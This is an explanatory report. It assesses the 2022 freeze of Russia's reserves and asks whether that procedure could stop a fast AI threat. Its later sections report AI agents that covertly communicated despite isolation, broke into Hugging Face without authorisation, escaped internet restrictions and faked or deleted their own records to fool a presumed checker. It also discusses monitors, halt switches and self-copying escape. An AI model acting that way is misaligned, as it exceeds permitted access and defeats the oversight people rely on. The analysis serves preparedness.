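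The model did well in one good test. Its 2022 version, which used early data on trade and finance and was not fitted to the exchange rate, predicted that the rouble would return to its pre-war level around February 2023, which is about when it did, and eventually settle at 92 to the dollar. The actual rate later settled at around 95. The forecast dates from September 2022, when the crash and recovery were already known but the later decline was not. The model missed the swings around the Wagner Group's mutiny in 2023, and it does not explain why Russia escaped a full financial crisis in the spring of 2022.

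### Why the exchange rate is a poor measure

The rouble's exchange rate was unreliable evidence of whether the sanctions were working. In a speech in Warsaw on 26 March 2022, Biden said that sanctions had almost immediately reduced the rouble "to rubble". Within two weeks it was back at its pre-war level, and sceptics could cite the recovery as a sign that the sanctions had failed.

In the model, two different sanctions can leave Russians equally worse off but move the exchange rate in opposite directions. Suppose the coalition lowers the price Russia gets for its exports by 10% and takes a tenth of its foreign assets. Russia can then afford 10% fewer imports, and the rouble falls by 6.7% because dollars are scarcer. If the coalition instead raises the price of everything Russia imports by 10%, Russia can again afford about 10% fewer imports, but it also spends fewer dollars on them, so the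 rouble rises by 3.3%.

Lorenzoni and Werning also found, in *A Minimalist Model for the Ruble During the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, that limits on sales to Russia can strengthen the rouble, and they called the exchange rate an inadequate signal of whether sanctions work. In 2022 the coalition restricted Russia's imports much more than its exports, so the rouble's strength that summer was partly a result of the sanctions.

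### What the freeze took from Russia's war effort

Consumption is a better measure, and on that measure the freeze looks minor. For the period to September 2024, Itskhoki and Mukhin estimate that import restrictions lowered Russian consumption by 7%, export sanctions by 1.8%, and the freeze, combined with changes in the central bank's other reserves, by 0.6%. Together these losses are equivalent to a permanent 0.9% fall in consumption.

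This method may undervalue the reserves, because it treats them like an endowment that yields a modest income for ever. A government at war might prefer to spend the whole sum in three years. But Russia does not seem to have been short of foreign currency at first. By the end of 2022 it was rebuilding its reserves, which it would probably not have done if it could not pay for imports. It had trouble buying Western chips because sellers refused, and it could pay its soldiers in roubles.

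The freeze could hurt Russia more as the war goes on. Russia's export earnings have fallen since 2022, and Singh said in May 2024 that the liquid part of the National Wealth Fund had shrunk by nearly half since the war began. If oil prices collapsed, Russia would need the frozen $300 billion much more than it did in the summer of 2022.

Singh admitted in the same speech that some Russian indicators had turned out better than many projections, "including my own". In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by about 2%, according to the first official estimate. Singh called this resilience a façade. Defence spending had nearly tripled to about a third of the budget, inflation was 8%, and the policy rate was 16%. Imports from coalition countries had fallen by almost three quarters.

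These signs of strain are real, but the freeze caused few of them. Military spending pushed up inflation and interest rates, and export controls and departing companies account for most of the fall in imports. Singh was defending the sanctions as a whole, for which the evidence is stronger than for the freeze alone.

### Effective or wasted?

The best case for the freeze is that, although it could not stop the war, it hurt Russia at almost no cost to the countries that imposed it. In Itskhoki and Mukhin's model, the freeze transfers wealth from Russia to the rest of the world. Limits on Russian energy exports, by contrast, raised consumer prices elsewhere by about 1% in the first months. Because of the freeze, Russia's central bank had to face the worst bank run and currency panic of the war with emergency rules instead of dollars. The freeze also left Russia with less money to absorb later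 shocks, and interest on the frozen reserves has since helped to pay for Ukraine's defence.

Fishman argues, in the title of an essay excerpted on the website of CNAS, an American think tank, that the United States "wasted" its most powerful economic weapon. The first argument for that view is that the coalition used the freeze without having gained any deterrence from threatening it. The coalition then kept buying Russian energy at very high prices, so Russia's new earnings soon made up for the frozen money. Nabiullina needed the reserves most in March, and by the summer the central bank was dealing with too strong a rouble.

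Some critics conclude that the coalition should have banned Russian oil on the same day. Itskhoki and Mukhin's assumptions support Singh's fear that this would have raised Russia's income. They put Russia's share of the world oil market at 12.5% and assume that buyers hardly reduce their consumption when prices rise. If Russia exported 10% less and nobody else filled the gap, world supply would fall by 1.25%. The price would then have to rise by about 25% to reduce demand by the same amount, which would more than make up for Russia's lost sales.

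A tariff or a price cap would avoid this problem, because it takes money from Russia without taking oil off the market. The G7 did not cap the price of Russian crude until December 2022. If the coalition missed a chance in February, it was probably to combine the freeze with a cap. Itskhoki and Mukhin say it is unclear whether sanctions aimed at export revenue could have made a financial crisis in Russia unavoidable. A cap also depends on shipping and insurance rules, which took the G7 months to negotiate.

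The freeze therefore seems to have been useful but oversold. It did what the joint statement said it would do, when Russia most needed its reserves. Officials who suggested it would wreck the Russian economy were counting on a panic, which ended after about a month.

### Something to bargain with

Fishman wrote in February 2025 that the reserves would give Donald Trump important leverage in peace talks, because Putin would be desperate to recover them. Fishman also expected Zelensky to press for the money to go to Ukraine's reconstruction. The two uses conflict because the coalition cannot offer Russia money it has promised to Ukraine.

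Hilgenstock and colleagues, who favour confiscation, reply that confiscated assets could still be used in negotiations. They say the coalition could return the money or deduct it from the reparations Russia owes. Returning it would be difficult once Ukraine had spent it. A deduction is worth something to Russia only if it expects to pay reparations, and it has shown no sign of that. So far Russia has tried to recover its reserves through the courts, and has not ended the war to get them back.

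### The dollar and the euro

Hilgenstock and colleagues count $167 billion in assets that foreign companies have written off or that Russia has seized since 2022, nearly all of it belonging to companies from the G7. Most of these losses would probably have happened without the freeze, since the war and the other sanctions gave companies plenty of reason to leave and Russia plenty of reason to retaliate.

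Yellen worried that the freeze would reduce trust in the dollar. In the second quarter of 2026 the dollar made up 56.70% of the world's foreign-currency reserves, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Its share was about two thirds in 2015–16, when it began to decline, six years before the freeze. Hilgenstock and colleagues also report that the combined share of the G7, Swiss and Australian currencies was 94.1% in mid-2021 and 93.7% in 2024.

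The dollar's share of reserves can fall even when no central bank sells dollars. Suppose a central bank holds $60 billion and euros worth $40 billion. If the euro rises by 10% against the dollar, the euros are worth $44 billion and the dollar's share drops from 60% to 57.7%. In an IMF article, *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025) found that exchange rates explained nearly all of the fall in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2025. A year later the share fell slightly again as central banks' euro claims rose, according to Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026).

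Brad Setser and Alex Etra think people pay far too much attention to these quarterly figures. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), they write that the world's reserves and the dollar part of them have changed little in ten years. Governments have been building up foreign assets outside their reserves. China's state banks hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, and Japan's public pension fund holds almost as many as the Japanese government has in its reserves. Holding assets this way would give poor protection against a freeze, because the coalition can also block a state bank, as it did with VTB.

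There is some evidence that sanctions affect which currencies countries hold in their reserves. Gefang, Hall and Tavlas (2026), in *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves*, studied 53 countries from 1999 to 2023 and found that sanctions and trade links had the most influence on this choice. Their method removed anything that affected every country in the same year, which would include a worldwide loss of confidence after February 2022. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the Russian freeze caused such a loss. They also found that reserves change slowly, so some of the damage Yellen feared may still be to come.

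Central banks' plans have changed more than their holdings. A 2026 survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds found for the first time that more of them planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them (Mann, *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*, 2026). Only 5% of reserve managers were thinking of adding dollars, while 16% were thinking of adding euros and 32% gold (La Tribune, *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro*, 2026).

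Reserve managers prefer the euro to the dollar, even though the EU holds more than two thirds of the frozen money. This suggests that the main reason for the dollar's unpopularity is something specific to the United States, not the freeze. La Tribune mentions protectionism and unstable political decisions alongside geopolitical tension. The interest in gold fits a fear of sanctions better, since nobody abroad can freeze gold in a country's own vaults.

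### Gold

Hilgenstock and colleagues' argument that the freeze left the make-up of the world's reserves unchanged has a gap, because it relies on data that cover only currencies and so miss any move into gold. By the end of 2025 gold made up 27% of official reserves, up from 20% a year earlier, and had overtaken US government bonds, at 22%, according to European Central Bank figures reported in The Northern Miner's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries in global reserve shift* (2026). All dollar assets together still made up 42%.

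Most of that jump came from gold's higher price. Gold rose by about 60% in 2025, and the European Central Bank warned that the change was largely due to valuation, according to Digital Watch's *ECB says gold now exceeds US Treasuries in official reserves* (2026). If gold starts at 20% of reserves and its price rises by 60% while everything else stays the same, its share rises to almost 29% without any purchases.

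The tonnage is a better guide. Central banks added an average of 473 tonnes a year between 2010 and 2021, according to FXStreet's *Gold demand surged to record level in third quarter* (2025). They bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 in 2025, according to Private Banker International's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries as top global reserve asset* (2026). Purchases fell to 57 tonnes in the first quarter of 2026 and recovered to 289 in the second, according to Kitco's *Gold demand proves resilient despite Q2 selloff as central banks return* (2026). They reached 321 tonnes in the third quarter, 42% more than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Central Banks’ Gold Purchases, Gold ETF Inflows Support Global Gold Demand* (2026).

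Central bank gold purchases doubled in the year of the freeze and have stayed high, so the freeze probably contributed, though it is hard to say how much. China, Poland, Turkey and India have bought the most since 2022. China has an obvious reason to fear a freeze, but Poland, the largest reported buyer in the second quarter of 2026, has almost none because it belongs to the EU and NATO. It may instead be buying gold because of the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

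Central banks also respond to the price of gold. Gold lost about a quarter of its value after the war between the United States and Iran began in late February 2026. A World Gold Council strategist told Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, that lower prices may have encouraged some central banks to buy more. Turkey instead sold or lent 130 tonnes soon after the war began. Buyers do not disclose nearly two thirds of the estimated purchases, so their motives can only be guessed.

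Central banks' extra gold purchases put a rough ceiling on the effect. From 2022 to 2025 the banks bought about 2,000 tonnes more than they would have at the earlier average rate. That gold is worth some $250 billion at the mid-2026 price of about $4,000 an ounce. Even if the freeze caused all the extra purchases, they would equal about 2% of the $13.22 trillion that central banks hold in foreign currencies.

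## Whether the same procedure would work against a fast AI threat

In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is difficult or impossible. If this happened suddenly, governments might have to act together as fast as they did in February 2022, or faster. Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, an article for The European Journal of International Law, said the speed of international coordination on the freeze was unparalleled. Nobody writing about AI emergencies appears to have cited the freeze as a precedent, so the comparison is this report's own. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, looked for lessons in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic.

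In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills. It calls the break-in the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. The incident fell short of a loss of control, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off.

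### The 2022 timeline beside a break-in lasting hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

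An agent first got into Hugging Face's systems at about 04:40 UTC on Saturday 11 July. More began joining at about 06:00, and hundreds joined around noon. At about 16:00 one agent gained deeper access, and the group started to spread through the company's systems. Most of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on Sunday. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, but does not know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on Monday.

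The table shows the time since the first hour of each event. The later dates for the break-in come from a technical report by OpenAI, which gives days but not hours, so those rows show a range.

| Hours from start | Break-in (from 04:40 UTC, 11 July 2026) | Freeze (from 03:00 UTC, 24 February 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents gain deeper access and spread | EU leaders have yet to meet |
| 21 | Most agents stop running | EU leaders meet but do not agree on SWIFT |
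| 43–67 | Hugging Face locks out the rest | Joint statement, at hour 67 |
| 92–106 | The attack is over, but OpenAI does not know its agents did it | EU and American bans take effect |
| 115–139 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | British ban takes effect, at hour 134 |
| 211–235 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | Swiss ban is in force, since hour 206 |
| 427–451 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | SWIFT has disconnected the first banks |

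At the pace of 2022, leaders would have issued their joint statement just before midnight UTC on Monday 13 July. By then the agents would have had deeper access for more than two days, and most would have stopped almost two days earlier. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the actions failed, but the agents took one every 20 to 25 seconds on average. At that rate, they would take roughly 10,000 to 12,000 actions during 67 hours of diplomacy.

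This comparison makes the governments look faster than they would have been, because it counts from a moment when nobody outside the group of agents knew about the attack. If we count from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the joint statement would have come on 22 or 23 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving that family of models.

The weekend helped officials in 2022 because the main markets were closed for two days and Russia could not easily sell its bonds. It did not slow the agents, which did most of their damage on a Saturday.

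But governments can act faster than the 67 hours the coalition took. The coalition had no agreed plan for the reserves, and in 1990 President Bush blocked Iraqi and Kuwaiti assets on the day of the invasion. A government with a drafted order and a phone number for the right person at OpenAI could perhaps have acted before the agents gained deeper access at hour 11, if it had heard about the problem almost at once.

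OpenAI could have acted much sooner than any government. Under rules it adopted in August, its monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune (2026). If a monitor had spotted the first intrusion at 04:40, staff following these rules would have stopped the agents by 05:40, before most of them had joined in.

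In an emergency that lasts hours, whoever runs the AI system has to respond first. Governments become essential if the operator cannot stop the system, refuses to, or has lost track of where it is running. Those emergencies might last for days or weeks, and the experience of 2022 is more useful for them.

### Warning and blame

American intelligence agencies warned allied governments of Russia's invasion four months ahead, but the first signs of trouble with an AI system are likely to appear inside the company that built it. In May, for example, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for each other, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and advised that there was no need to stop it.

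A week later the agents overloaded and crashed an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. New agents were exchanging messages again the next day. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

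Counting from 26 May, the warning period was 46 days. That is enough time to prepare a response, but only if someone notices the signals and takes them seriously. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no common view of which warning signs mattered. Detection depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks.

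Even when a company knows about an incident, it may be slow to report it. An OpenAI agent got into a system connected with Australia's public health insurance in June 2026, and the company notified the authorities in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable, according to *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary in The Beijing News (罗, 2026).

The coalition also knew whom to act against, because Putin had announced the invasion on television. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. According to Paganini (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had been told of it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

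Hugging Face could lock the agents out without identifying a culprit, but a government that wants to shut down an AI system has to know which computers it is running on. METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. An emergency plan would have to rely on the narrower investigation.

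Joint action would be hardest if governments disagreed about who was responsible. Wilkinson and colleagues think the dispute over where Covid came from helped prevent a coordinated response. If AI agents attacked American banks from servers in several countries, Washington might at first suspect a hostile state, and the accused government would have little reason to cooperate.

In the months before the invasion, French and German officials doubted the American intelligence, but they agreed to plan in case it was right. Governments that disagree about the danger from AI could do the same, since drafting an emergency order does not commit them to any view of how likely the emergency is.

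### A plan, and a rule for starting it

The White House had rehearsed its response to an invasion, but the allies had to improvise the reserve freeze. They managed it because the measure was simple, with one target and few custodians. Stopping an AI system that runs in one company's data centre might be just as simple. If the system had spread to many places, officials would have to find each copy, isolate it and check what it had changed. That would be more like the export controls, which took months to prepare, than the freeze.

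They would also have to decide when an incident becomes an emergency. In 2022 nobody had to debate whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an AI loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

OpenAI's August rule sets a threshold of this kind for one company, and an incident on 20 September tested it. An agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions to ask an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). 罗 writes that staff were confused about whether to pause the run.

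The agent did little harm, but 18 minutes of good monitoring were much less useful because nobody had made sure that the next step worked. Officials had an easier task in 2022 because they had imposed hundreds of sanctions before and knew that banks would obey. No government has seriously practised stopping a runaway AI system, so exercises would probably matter more than they did for the freeze.

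In both cases, publishing the plan could warn its target. The Americans kept quiet about the freeze for fear that Russia would move its money, and an AI system might read an emergency plan that governments had published. METR's investigation gives a reason to take this seriously. The agents had read the public paper describing their test and wrongly concluded that a second program would check how they had obtained their answers. They then worked hard on ways of faking or deleting their own records. Governments could still publish who may order a halt and on what grounds, while keeping the technical details secret.

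### Legal power

The coalition froze the reserves in days because it could add a few lines to existing law. The United States has since shown that it can act against an AI company in the same way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let Anthropic restore them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

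The order supports the idea that existing powers can be used in new emergencies. Congress had not passed a law for withdrawing AI models, and the department used the kind of controls it had used against Russia. Anthropic could also carry out the order by itself, as Euroclear could carry out the EU's ban on dealings with Russia's central bank.

But taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from running it. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it never intended to release, so an order that only withdrew models from sale would not have applied to that model. A halt order would have to cover training, testing and a company's own use of its models.

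The law behind the American freeze might not apply either, because it covers dealings with foreign governments and companies, and a system that an American company built and ran in Texas might have no foreign owner. Lawyers could look for another legal basis, but it would be better to find one before an emergency.

Each jurisdiction would also need its own rule. In 2022 Britain's ban came more than a day after the American one. That delay was a tolerable risk for a central bank's deposits, but an AI system that could move between data centres would have good reason to move to whichever jurisdiction acted last.

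### Who could switch it off

The freeze worked because a few institutions, above all Euroclear, held most of the reserves Russia wanted to use. Computing power for advanced AI is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI found in a 2025 count, cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, that the United States hosted most of the world's AI supercomputers, with China second. A small number of companies run the largest data centres, and few companies can make the most advanced chips.

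These two kinds of concentration are useful on different timescales. Restricting chip sales works slowly, like an oil embargo, because data centres can keep using the chips they already have. Wilkinson and colleagues mention chips that could report where and how they are used, but say that these do not yet exist at scale. In an emergency lasting hours, the useful party is the data centre's operator, which can stop the machines at once and so has a role like Euroclear's in the freeze.

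OpenAI has now built such a switch, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company runs its research jobs through a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Each job needs permission to keep running the model, and its computers store that permission for a short time before checking it again. This causes the delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. The halt works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If the Control Room fails, OpenAI's most advanced research models stop as well.

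With this system, the September run could have ended about 19 minutes after the agent's first suspicious step if the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt. A halt also has the legal advantage that a freeze has over confiscation, because OpenAI keeps its model and can restart it if the alarm was false.

The switch works only on computers that OpenAI controls. If someone stole a model, or if a model copied itself elsewhere, the switch would not work on that copy, just as no foreign custodian could block the gold in the Bank of Russia's own vaults.

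An AI system might copy itself while governments negotiate, which Russia's reserves could not do. Suppose a system could set up a copy at one new site every six hours, and each copy could do the same. After the 67 hours that leaders needed in 2022, the number would have doubled 11 times, to 2,048. The coalition could still call the freeze a success if a few per cent of the reserves escaped, but in this example a single missed copy could start the process again.

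Real copies would face limits that the example ignores. The most capable models need many expensive chips working together, and the owners of those chips would probably notice an unauthorised copy running on them. Each new copy would also need hardware that no earlier copy was using. The concentration of computing power therefore helps protect against the largest systems. It gives much less protection against smaller but still dangerous systems that can run on ordinary rented machines, or against models whose files are already public.

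An AI system needs computers, just as Russia needed the coalition's banks to sell its euros. The AI system's dependence is greater, since Russia could still earn new money from oil and gas. But everybody else needs the computers too. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a possible crisis in which the major AI providers fail at the same time and take down banking, healthcare and food distribution around the world. A government that ordered all of those providers to halt would cause much the same crisis.

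The coalition acted within days when a measure cost its own economies little, but took months to act on Russian oil. Pausing one company's research model is cheap, so a government could order it quickly. Closing large commercial data centres would cost far more, and judging by 2022, leaders would hesitate, ask for exemptions and look for something milder. They would probably also leave on the machines that run hospitals and payment systems, as the EU left Sberbank connected to SWIFT.

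### Whether China would have to join

The coalition did not need China's help in 2022. It froze about half of Russia's reserves and accepted that it could not reach the gold or the yuan. Shutting down half of the world's data centres would be a poor result against an AI system that could keep running in the other half.

If the system ran only in the United States or Europe, the coalition that froze the reserves might be enough. If it had reached computers in China, or a Chinese company had built it, the Chinese government would have to act as well. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the two countries could reach an enforceable agreement now. They say the US government has no incentive to bind its own industry, and the Chinese government cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' models.

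There is a reasonable case for more optimism about an emergency. In 2022 the coalition asked other countries to punish Russia, one of China's partners, and China had nothing to gain from joining. A runaway AI system would have no government behind it and might threaten Chinese banks and power stations as much as American ones. Wilkinson and colleagues list equal harm to all the major powers among the conditions that make cooperation after a crisis more likely. China could also shut down a data centre without letting in inspectors.

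Beijing would still have to believe the warning. If Washington asked it to switch off its largest data centres, Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the emergency was real or a pretext for holding back a competitor. They would want evidence, and the best evidence might include details that the American company or its government wanted to keep secret. Washington would be just as suspicious of a similar request from Beijing.

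After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel should save time, because officials will not have to work out whom to call, but it does not oblige either side to act. Singh and Seibert had been talking for almost three months before the invasion, and each had learned what governments on the other side would accept. An American and a Chinese official would need many calls about small incidents before they could rely on each other in a large one.

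On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something wider, calling on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

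The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so it would bring in governments that the 2022 coalition left out. The compact's section on disclosing incidents could help with late warnings. But the proposed compact sets out principles and does not specify who would switch off what. The G20's members would also need a long time to negotiate such a procedure, and a far smaller group did most of the work in 2022. One workable arrangement might be for a small group of countries with the largest data centres to make the decisions and use the compact to persuade others to accept them.

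### Making it stick

Banks and custodians enforced the freeze, and some did so before the law required it. AI companies have also shown some willingness to stop on their own. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and then delayed a new model whose safety its researchers doubted. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. 罗 asks whether these calls express real fear or serve the interests of companies that are already ahead. Either motive might lead a company to obey a halt order, but a company hoping to gain from a slowdown might want its rivals to stop first.

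A company also has to know which models it has to stop. The EU took 15 months to count the Russian assets it had frozen, but the delay did not matter much because every bank was already under orders not to pay. An overlooked AI model, however, can keep working until someone finds it. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving the models' family, then discovered one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

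An AI system can also leave behind data that remains dangerous after the system stops. On 19 July, a week after most of the attackers had stopped, agents built on a different OpenAI model found stolen access data that the earlier ones had stored, and used it to regain administrator rights on an internal server. Stopping the agents had not been enough to end the incident, and responders had to rebuild parts of the company's systems.

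The freeze has lasted partly because it earns money for Ukraine and costs nobody in the coalition much income. A halted AI model, by contrast, earns its owner nothing while competitors may be catching up. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

Short pauses may be enough if engineers can find the fault and fix it. In July, OpenAI's first attempt went wrong because the company repaired the technical weakness without recognising that the agents were working together, and restarted its tests two days after taking the compromised server offline. A halt would need a rule for ending it, based on evidence that the cause is gone. The joint statement of 2022 had no such rule for the reserves, but they could stay frozen until one was agreed, while an AI company would press for an answer within days.

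### Planning ahead, and the objections

The studies from RAND and Chatham House both recommend that governments prepare before an emergency, but they concentrate on different stages. Somani and colleagues deal mainly with the response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They recommend that developers write down who makes which decisions as an incident gets worse, and practise the procedure regularly. They also think governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents, protect employees who speak up and keep track of large amounts of computing power. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

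Wilkinson and colleagues are more interested in the agreements that a crisis could make possible. They suggest drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties now, with the main duties settled and optional parts that governments could choose from to fit the crisis. Their example is an American-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators, was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016.

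That is encouraging about drafting, but the amendment still had to wait for political agreement. A treaty drafted in advance would have been little help on the morning of 11 July. The paper's other proposals would be more useful in the first days. It proposes that government AI safety institutes have a formal role in emergencies instead of only giving advice, and it suggests teams of experts from allied countries to help diagnose an incident. It also recommends back-channels between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, because large multilateral meetings are too slow.

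The 2022 freeze supports most of this. The officials' regular calls that winter served as a back-channel and saved time, even though most of the discussion had been about other sanctions. The freeze gives less support to the idea that governments need a treaty, because the coalition's joint statement had no legal force and each government then acted under its own law.

One objection to emergency plans is that they would produce too many false alarms. Suppose companies carry out 10,000 large AI runs a year and one is dangerous. A monitor that catches the dangerous run but also flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for one real one. Staff who had seen 50 false alarms in a row might well dismiss the next alarm, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they decided the test could continue.

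How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm pauses a single run for an hour, the pauses are worthwhile as long as one disaster would do more harm than about 100 of them. Closing every large data centre in the G7 a hundred times a year would be absurd. Automatic action therefore makes sense for the small first step, which the operator can take by itself. Before anything bigger, someone should check whether the operator's own halt has failed.

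False alarms were hardly an issue in 2022, so the freeze offers little guidance on how to handle them. It does suggest preferring measures that governments can reverse. If the coalition had frozen the reserves by mistake, it could have released them the next day.

The other main objection is that governments would abuse the power. A minister who could halt any AI system by declaring an emergency could use that power to punish a company that had offended the government, or to help a favoured competitor. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that emergency powers take effect only under conditions defined beforehand, and that courts and the public be able to scrutinise their use. The powers would include demanding data from companies quickly and temporarily limiting what their systems may do.

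Fixed conditions for emergency action would make it harder for a minister to invent an emergency. They would also make false alarms worse, since a minister could not dismiss an obviously mistaken alert, and a hostile state or a business rival might trigger a response on purpose. A compromise would be to let fixed conditions start a short pause and require a named official to justify anything longer.

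The freeze shows how emergency powers grow. The EU now blocks the Russian money indefinitely under a regulation that rests on an emergency clause and describes its measures as "exceptional and temporary", as the Swedish research institute SIEPS noted. Just Security, an American legal website, compares the EU's use of such powers with that of American presidents, who have invoked emergencies to cancel student debt and rewrite trade policy. It argues that the more aggressively the EU used its emergency powers, the more resistance it met from politicians and courts.

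An AI halt order could expire after a few days unless a court or parliament extended it. The risk is that someone uses the extension as leverage, as happened in the EU, where each renewal of the freeze gave a single government, Hungary, a chance to demand something in return. A simple majority vote would reduce that risk, but legislators would still face pressure from a company that was losing money every day, and they might have to decide before investigators had finished.
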